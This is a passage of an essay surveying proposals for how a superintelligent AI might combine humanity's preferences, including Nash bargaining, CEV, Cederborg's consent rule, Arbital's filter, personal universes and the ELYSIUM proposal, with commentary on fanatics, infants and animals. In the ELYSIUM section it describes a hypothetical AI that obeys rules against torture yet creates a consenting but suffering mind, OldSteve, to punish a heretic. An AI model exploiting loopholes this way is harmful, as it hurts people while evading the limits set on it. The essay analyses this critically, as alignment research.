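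The AI safety researcher known as davidad proposed Nash bargaining from a random-dictator baseline in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). When Cederborg objected, davidad explained that the dictator could choose only among *Pareto improvements* on a world without superintelligence, changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. The dictator therefore could not choose to hurt heretics.

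Cederborg replied that nothing else would qualify either. He imagined Gregg and Jeff, who each find it intolerable for an AI to exist and leave heretics unpunished. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Any AI that helps anyone therefore makes the world worse for Gregg or Jeff, and two such people in a population of billions would rule out every improvement.

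A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* thought that fanatics might accept compensation. In their example, nine heretics and one fanatic can make twenty cakes. The fanatic loses 1 point for each cake a heretic gets and gains 1 for each cake he gets. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he is better off by 2 and nobody is worse off. Cederborg answered that some people would refuse any compensation. The commenter eventually agreed that davidad's baseline would leave the AI unable to act, and suggested comparing outcomes with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg replied that someone might tolerate an idle AI, because it is not really in charge of anything, but not an active one that punished nobody.

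A rule that gives everyone a veto has to work for the most stubborn person alive, even though such people may be extremely rare and the commenter thought their demands pathological. If the rule fails, the AI does nothing, which is far better than the lesser punishment. Cederborg worried more that designers would relax the rule until it allowed some actions. He expected that people who were only just willing to accept a deal would then have the most influence, and that they would demand control over how other people live in return.

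### Any AI that serves a group

Cederborg had already written in 2023 that the problem was not limited to the parliament. His January 2025 paper, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, develops this claim. It argues that an AI built to do what a group wants would be extremely bad for individuals however its designers defined the group's wishes, and that changing the definition would only change who benefits.

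One rule in his survey adds up everyone's utilities after scaling them to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out a person's scores for the options are. Suppose an ordinary person thinks half the options are excellent and the other half terrible. After scaling, the gap between her best and worst options is 2. Bob thinks exactly one option is good and all the others are equally worthless, so his gap is about √n, where n is the number of options. With 10^22 options, Bob outvotes about 50 billion ordinary people who consider his choice the worst possible, whether or not he chose it out of malice.

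Cederborg thought the problems with these rules had a common cause, which is that the AI adopts preferences about each person but gives that person almost no say in which ones. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. Dave wants to stay as he is. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any views about autonomy. The AI must change Dave to do what the group wants, but must leave him alone to give him a real say over preferences about himself. Cederborg concluded that no AI can do both, and proposed a consent rule to give each person that say.

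The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but Cederborg also claimed that a group-serving AI would probably be worse for individuals than extinction. He argued that a group is a different kind of thing from its members, as a person is from his cells, so serving one need not help the other. But a group's wishes, unlike a person's, come from its members, who nearly all oppose being hurt and usually want to protect the people they love. Most people therefore have some reason to expect good treatment, though a hated minority has much less. How bad such an AI would be depends on how many people want to harm others, how strongly they want it and how the rule counts their wishes. Cederborg's examples show that several plausible rules can give a few people enormous power, but not how likely that is.

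In the comments, Seth Herd agreed that people should examine an AI's proposed goals long before anyone builds it, but he thought Cederborg had picked the wrong goals to examine. He expected developers to build AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather it served their own goals than everyone's. Another commenter agreed and added that any method of combining thousands of people's values requires its designer to make value judgements, so the result is really the designer's own idea of what is good. Cederborg answered that an instruction-following AI might come first and an AI serving humanity later, which is the order Arbital recommends. He said the first AI might not give people enough time to find flaws in the plan for the second, and noted that nobody had spotted the parliament's flaw for years. Herd agreed with nearly all of this but still thought the goals developers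 were already pursuing needed attention first.

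## Rules that would ignore or contain preferences about others

A designer worried about fanatics could tell the machine not to count their wishes. Yudkowsky considered such rules in 2004 and refused to write any of them into CEV's starting procedure.

### Why the 2004 proposal had no filter

The most obvious filter would extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. Yudkowsky thought this unnecessary, because CEV would already extrapolate people's judgement that compassion is better. He also thought it dangerous, because it would complicate the design, leaving more room for error, and might exclude something that made more sense than the programmers realised. It would also replace whatever humanity would come to think with the programmers' present opinion.

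For similar reasons, he disliked the idea of giving wise and kind people more influence. Somebody would have to define wisdom and kindness, and if the programmers did it, they would be "taking over the world by proxy".

His refusal was less absolute than it sounds, because he accepted programmers having a small influence over the result. He held that they may switch the machine off but may not steer it. Yet if plain CEV produced something they wanted no part of, he would let them try a couple of alternatives. One was to extrapolate an idealised human being "with an initial push toward altruism", which is close to the filter he had rejected. He justified this by measuring the programmers' influence in bits. Choosing one of three procedures conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information. He wanted them to rethink their whole strategy if the first attempt failed, and thought that anyone who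 needed more than three attempts was incompetent.

### The exchange with Christian Rovner

A reader named Christian Rovner raised the most obvious danger of having no filter. He was uncomfortable that nothing in the design stopped 80 per cent of humanity from disenfranchising the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner's morality treated some things as wrong whatever anyone thought of them, while CEV put them to a vote. But a machine can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them. If most extrapolated people did not believe in a particular right, their view might prevail.

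Yudkowsky then asked Rovner whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to hold power over him even if he did not share that idea. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner replied. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would already fix the machine's structure in favour of individuals. Rovner decided that he must be a pure libertarian, and said that he did not impose this on others because libertarianism is about not imposing. Yudkowsky asked him not to impose it on humankind either. Rovner took imposing it to mean forcing people to live in a society where they could not impose their will on one another. Yudkowsky said it meant choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf.

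Yudkowsky conceded in this exchange that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest contact without consent, but he was no longer sure. He guessed that whatever replaced the starting procedure would have a bill of rights, which might bind every later system forever, though he expected that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

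That is a good reason for a designer to distrust his own list, but leaving the list out is not neutral either. Yudkowsky acknowledged elsewhere in the essay that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Including ten rights, three of them mistaken, would leave people with three bad rules, but if the designer included none, a minority could lose all ten to a hostile extrapolated majority. The ten are also unlikely to be equally doubtful. He could include a right not to be tortured and leave out a right to own land if he were much less sure of it.

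### Counting only what Steve would accept

Cederborg proposed a narrower filter after showing how fanatics could exploit a parliament of delegates. Under the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the machine takes a preference about Steve, an ordinary person, into account only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- The preference "counts as concern for the well being of Steve".
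- Steve would approve of the machine taking it into account.

Everyone else gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish to torment heretics meets neither condition, so the machine ignores it and the heretics don't have to make concessions to avoid torment. Cederborg thought that any commonsense reading of the terms would have this result. He proposed the rule as necessary for a safe design but did not claim that it was sufficient.

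The rule treats kind wishes better than Dworkin's does, because it counts a parent's love. It also gives a liberal result in the invented version of the 1967 reform, where five people wanted sexual freedom for themselves, 45 liberals wanted it for them and 40 others opposed it. The liberals' wishes count because the five would approve of them, and the opponents' wishes don't count if they come from disgust.

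But suppose all 40 opponents sincerely believe that homosexual acts ruin the lives of the men who take part. Their wishes would then look like concern for those men's well-being and would be counted, so the tally would be 50 to 40 again. With 60 such opponents, Parliament would have kept the ban. An inquisitor who wanted to burn a heretic to save him from hell could argue on the same grounds that his wish should count.

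A designer could tighten the well-being condition by asking whether granting the wish would actually benefit Steve. The machine would then need a theory of what is good for people, which is the kind of judgement Yudkowsky refused to make on humanity's behalf. Alternatively, the machine could use Steve's own idea of what is good for him. This would exclude the inquisitor, but the condition would then make very little difference, since Steve would usually approve of anything he thought was good for him. It would matter mainly for people who cannot form such an idea, such as infants.

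The rule's result for Prude and Lewd depends on how their motives are interpreted. If each man is merely meddling in what the other reads, the rule removes both wishes, and only Lewd reads the book. But Prude may want to protect Lewd from corruption, and Lewd may think that reading D. H. Lawrence would do Prude good. If sincere concern is enough for a wish to count, both wishes remain, and both men again prefer that Prude read the book rather than Lewd.

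The approval condition raises the question of which Steve has to approve. Steve may resent his sister's wish that he stop drinking, but be grateful for it after fifty years of extrapolated growing up. If the machine consults the older Steve, other people gain influence over the present Steve through the approval of someone he has not become. A man who comes to believe he deserves hell might even approve of the fanatics' wish to send him there. The machine could instead stop at what Steve would readily accept once somebody explained it, which is the limit Yudkowsky set for friends. This would protect Steve's present choices, including some he will regret.

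### Which wishes are about Steve

Someone also has to decide which preferences are about Steve. The table applies three tests to invented examples of a neighbour's wishes.

| The neighbour's wish | Does it mention Steve? | Would granting it affect Steve? | Would she drop it if a stranger were in his place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heretics should suffer (Steve is one) | No | Yes | No, if the stranger were a heretic too |
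| Nights should be quiet (Steve practises the trumpet) | No | Yes | No |
| The hens on Steve's farm should live outdoors | Yes | Yes | No |
| The park should have no benches, so that Steve cannot sleep there | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wish that heretics suffer is the most important one for the rule to exclude, and only the test of whether a wish affects Steve excludes it. But that test also covers the neighbour's wish for a quiet night, which she wants for her own sake. Steve need not approve of her wish, so the machine ignores it. The machine also ignores his wish to play the trumpet at night, because by the same test it is a preference about her.

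In 2024 Cederborg argued that his approach cannot lead to contradictions, because it gives people control over which preferences a machine adopts, not over what happens. He is right in this case, since the machine can consistently ignore both wishes. But then it has no guidance about the noise, and Steve can keep playing.

The hens have more at stake. Someone who wants them outdoors for the hens' sake wants Steve to open the cages. Her wish doesn't come from concern for Steve, and he doesn't approve of it, so the test lets him veto it. A slaveholder could use the test in the same way against abolitionists, and even against an enslaved woman's own wish to leave, since her leaving would affect him.

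To avoid that result, a designer must specify beforehand that the woman belongs to herself and that her leaving is not the slaveholder's business. The designer must also decide whether hens are entirely their owner's business. Cederborg's rule therefore depends on an account of what belongs to whom, like Nozick's view of rights as limits on collective choice.

### Dropping the parts that would ignore everyone else

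Arbital's fallback avoids this problem because it filters by people's character rather than by what each wish is about. If the project's contributors reject the first extrapolation, the second leaves out any part of a person that, given unchecked power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". Harsanyi's exclusion of malice likewise leaves out part of a person but still counts the rest.

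Arbital proposes rules meant to stop the contributors from using their vote to get a better deal. The machine weights them by what they contributed, and removes from their extrapolated thinking any idea that they might do better by rejecting the first result and waiting for the second. They can vote only on whether the result is too horrible to allow. The machine also removes worries about this check from other people's extrapolated thinking, so that nobody adjusts their wishes to pass it.

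Arbital calls this "poetic justice", because people who would override others cannot fairly complain when the contributors override them. This is a good answer to someone who believes that power entitles people to do as they like, but a weaker one to someone who would override others only to prevent a disaster, because the contributors vote no for the same reason.

The filter may also fail to exclude a paternalist, such as a doctor who, given absolute power, would put the whole world on a healthy diet without asking anyone. He cares about people's welfare but would not bother to extrapolate their wishes. On the most natural reading, Arbital's wording excludes only people who neither extrapolate others' wishes nor care about their welfare, so the doctor would still count. A stricter filter could exclude anyone who would act without consulting others. That would exclude the doctor, but it would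 also seem to exclude the part of a mother that vaccinates her baby without considering what the baby would want.

Arbital does not specify how large a "part" of a person is. Ruth's desire for a shorter commute, taken alone, includes no care for anyone else, and an AI acting only on that desire would destroy a village if doing so saved her ten minutes. An AI that tests each desire separately will therefore discard most of what people want for themselves. If it tests whole characters instead, a generally considerate man with one cruel prejudice will pass, and the AI will count his prejudice along with his other preferences.

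Another difficulty arises in the "selfish bastards" scenario, the case Arbital designed the fallback for, where 90 per cent of people would respect one another's rights but enjoy hurting artificial people. Whether the fallback removes this enjoyment depends on whether artificial people count as "others". If they do not, the 90 per cent pass the test, and the second extrapolation gives the same result as the first. If they do, the designers have decided in advance that artificial people matter, a question CEV was meant to leave to humanity. If the filter fails, the artificial people's last protection is the contributors' final vote, which depends on the contributors caring about them.

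### A domain for each person

Another approach separates people without changing their hostile wishes. If Ruth and her neighbour live in separate worlds, she can disapprove of what he reads without interfering with it.

In 2005 Russell Wallace argued for a version of this on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed superhuman AI. His proposal, *domain protection*, would divide the future into domains that follow their own paths and are protected from one another. By November he thought his idea and CEV might be closer than they had seemed. He accepted that a machine has to interpret what people want and objected mainly to the collective part of CEV. He would have had far fewer problems with CEV if people could opt out of whatever path the rest of humanity chose.

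Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, placed domain protection among plans that "lay down immutable pronouncements" to shape the rest of human history. He thought such plans were generally a bad idea because any person's ability to think through rules that will last forever is sharply limited. If Wallace's opt-out was a good idea, CEV should in theory adopt it by itself.

Wilson did not entirely trust that theory. He suspected that CEV's results would depend on its starting conditions much more than Yudkowsky might like. He preferred to adjust those conditions so that the machine would reach some conclusions more easily, rather than write the conclusions in as rules. Wallace had also remarked that even if having a hundred preconditions is bad, the right number is not necessarily zero. Wilson agreed, and thought Yudkowsky was too concerned with finding a single perfect solution.

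In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed separating people completely. He divided aligning an AI with humanity into learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thought merging was the hardest step, so he proposed to skip it by giving each person a simulated universe, run by a superintelligent AI and continually adjusted to that person's extrapolated volition. Someone could be a king, a slave or a villain there, and the universe would not have to be fair.

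Yampolskiy claimed that private universes would be better than a single compromise for everyone except agents who want the machine to serve other people less well. He also warned that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world that runs them. But his exception should be wider, because a private universe cannot satisfy kind external preferences either. Ruth wants her actual daughter to finish university. Simulating a daughter who graduates would not satisfy that preference, because the real one might still be failing in her own universe.

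Yampolskiy suggested that users should probably forget they were in a simulation, because knowing might make them feel that nobody else was real. Ruth would then wrongly believe that she had got what she wanted for her daughter. The same deception might satisfy a man who wants the robber to suffer. Neither would choose it if they knew, because each cares about what happens to a particular real person.

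People who want real company could share a universe, but they would need a set of values that suited them all. Every family or town that wanted to stay together would then face the problem of merging preferences, though Yampolskiy would let people leave a bad compromise by "divorce".

### ELYSIUM and the mind called OldSteve

*The ELYSIUM Proposal*, which Roko posted on LessWrong in October 2024, describes a similar plan. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI representing each person would build that person's utopia, subject to a few rules for everybody. Nobody could torture anyone against their will or use a utopia as a weapon.

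Cederborg objected in the comments that a clever AI could obey such rules and still hurt people. In his example, Bob wishes nobody harm but believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's AI therefore creates a mind called OldSteve, which is what Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he had a duty to exist, so he consents to his own creation. Nobody tortures him, but he suffers terribly because of how his mind works. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. Cederborg thinks people who write rules to contain an AI that wants to hurt Steve will eventually miss something, so it is safer not to give an AI that wish.

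Roko replied that the AIs enforcing the rules need not be weaker than the AIs they police, and that most human conflict comes from living close together. He suggested hiding Steve's existence from Bob's AI. He also suggested letting people stop something in another utopia by giving up as much computing power as it used, after which both amounts would be destroyed. He expected the prospect of losing computing power to make people negotiate.

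Cederborg pointed out that having to give up resources does little to deter people who need few of them. Suppose everyone has one unit of computing power, and ten people need only a tenth of a unit each. Together they can give up nine units to wipe out nine people they dislike, and still have all they need. Making people use votes from a budget to meddle had the same weakness, because the richer people are, the less it deters them.

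Roko admitted that he had no fully satisfactory way to stop people haggling over one another's utopias. He also expected that many people would want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top. He could find no clear line between a created person who willingly accepts a low position and one whom the creator has harmed. He thought the best available boundary was informed consent, along with tests of how miserable the created person was, but OldSteve's case shows that whoever designs a mind can design it to consent.

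### Starting with everyone, or with each person

Yudkowsky considered giving every individual their own wish. He accepted that humanity might eventually choose this arrangement, but rejected it as a starting point. People whose wishes are extrapolated together can still decide to separate. But if the programmers start by dividing the world into individual domains, no procedure remains for changing the division, so any mistake about who gets a domain or how domains interact is permanent. Yudkowsky called this "a one-way hatch", and added that he would have started with individuals if the hatch had opened the other way.

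Yudkowsky's main example was a six-month-old infant who does not yet want to become an adult. Under a rule of strict individual domains, a machine might make the child a vastly capable infant, and the parents' horror would not count unless something in the infant's extrapolated mind cared about it. He had the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call a rescue.

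He did not claim to know the right answer. People of the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with super-infants, or humanity might require every child to grow to the mental age of eighteen before deciding what to become next. Some people might believe in individual rights so strongly that they would give infants private universes whatever anyone else thought. If most extrapolated people came to agree with them, he wrote, they could correct his mistake "with no harm done", but if he started with individual domains, he would have made the choice for them.

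A defender of individual domains could answer that a collective start can also prevent later changes. If an extrapolated majority disenfranchised a minority, there might be nobody left who could reopen the question. Yudkowsky's guess about a permanent bill of rights shows that he expected the collective to bind its successors. The hatch argument therefore supports a collective start only if the first collective decision is unlikely to be disastrous. Wallace's opt-out would reduce that risk for adults who understand what they are opting out of, but an infant cannot use it.

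Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, offer an arrangement between the two. They argue that markets and democracy can cope with advanced AI and the settlement of space because they correct their mistakes over time. In one future they imagine, some planets mostly govern themselves under layers of shared rules, and the layers that cover more territory demand less. This keeps much of the benefit of separate domains, and people can revise the shared rules through the democratic institutions that make them. But those institutions respond to people who can vote, trade or sue.

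### Beings without a vote

The point about the infant applies to anyone who depends on other people's concern. In *Re: Raising kids*, Hal Finney (1997) described the general problem as "the private mistreatment of sentient beings". He expected that people would one day be able to create many kinds of minds and could torture them in the privacy of their own homes.

Personal universes could make that privacy nearly complete. Yudkowsky feared that a selfish majority might let anyone with computing power create minds and torture them. A system of personal universes would allow this unless its designers restricted what users could create. Yampolskiy mentioned that a simulated universe could be populated with philosophical zombies, beings that behave like people but experience nothing. If zombies were the only other inhabitants of each user's universe, cruelty there would have no victims. But someone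 would have to know how to build zombies and enforce their use, even for users who wanted to hurt beings that could feel.

The weighted-sum formula from the discussion of Martin shows exactly what happens to such beings when a machine ignores external preferences. The total gives a person's welfare a weight of 1 + Σ c_ij, where the 1 comes from her own preferences and the rest from other people's feelings about her. A hen has no utility of her own in the sum, so the 1 disappears and her weight is simply

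Σ_i c_ih

where c_ih is how much person *i* cares about hen *h*. Leave out external preferences and this is zero.

Suppose a cage raises a farmer's welfare by 0.01 units and lowers a hen's by 10. If the hen's welfare has zero weight, the total rises by 0.01 and the machine approves the cage. If a single resident cared about the hen one five-hundredth as much as about herself, the hen's welfare would have a weight of 0.002 and its loss would subtract 0.02 from the total, so the machine would reject the cage. Very little concern is enough to prevent cruelty when the gain from it is small, but a rule that ignores external preferences removes all of that concern. Martin could object to his own mistreatment under Dworkin's rule, but the only objection this kind of machine could register on behalf of the hens is Ruth's wish about them.

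One remedy is to give these beings a vote, but Arbital argues against including other mammals in the extrapolation. It says that people might be wrong that mammals matter morally, and that if they are right, CEV would reflect that anyway. It adds that extrapolated animals might want something dreadful, such as to rule over other suffering animals. Arbital notes that both arguments could also justify the builders in leaving out the rest of humanity. In the end it relies on the political difference that animals, unlike people, do not fund the project, permit it or get angry at being left out.

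Babies and isolated tribes do none of these things either, and Arbital includes them. It gives several reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems especially unkind, they will be present in the future the machine creates, their relatives might take offence, and including every living person keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons apply almost as well to hens, and people who love animals might take offence on their behalf. Only the simplicity of the boundary clearly favours leaving hens out. That may be a good reason for people who need to agree quickly, but it is unrelated to how much a hen can suffer.

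Giving created minds votes would pose a different danger. Goldstein and Salib believe that liberal societies will have to bring AIs into their economic and political order, but warn that AI voters who are easy to reproduce "could break the system". Anyone who could make a million copies of a mind that agreed with him could outvote a city. But without votes, the copies would have no say if he mistreated them. A society might give created minds rights without votes, but either voters would have to want those rights for them or designers would have to write them in.

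Another remedy is to extend Cederborg's well-being condition to beings who cannot vote. The machine would count a preference about a hen only if it came from concern for the hen's welfare. This would distinguish the activist from the sect that wants hens to suffer, which a rule based only on the strength of their wishes could not reliably do. It would also count the parents' wish that their infant grow up. But the hens' owner would have to lose his veto, and the designers would have to decide which beings have a welfare to be concerned about. People who disagree about abortion disagree partly about whether an embryo is such a being. Those who think it is would ask the machine to count their concern for the embryo against a woman's wishes about her own body.

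Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights, but he did want one such protection built into CEV, an instruction not to create sentient beings during the extrapolation. CEV may not need very detailed models of people's minds, but a detailed enough model might itself be a conscious person. Wilson listed this instruction among the few basic rules that the proposal kept. Yudkowsky saw that even this rule might prejudge a moral question by distorting the machine's prediction of what humanity would decide about which simulations are sentient.
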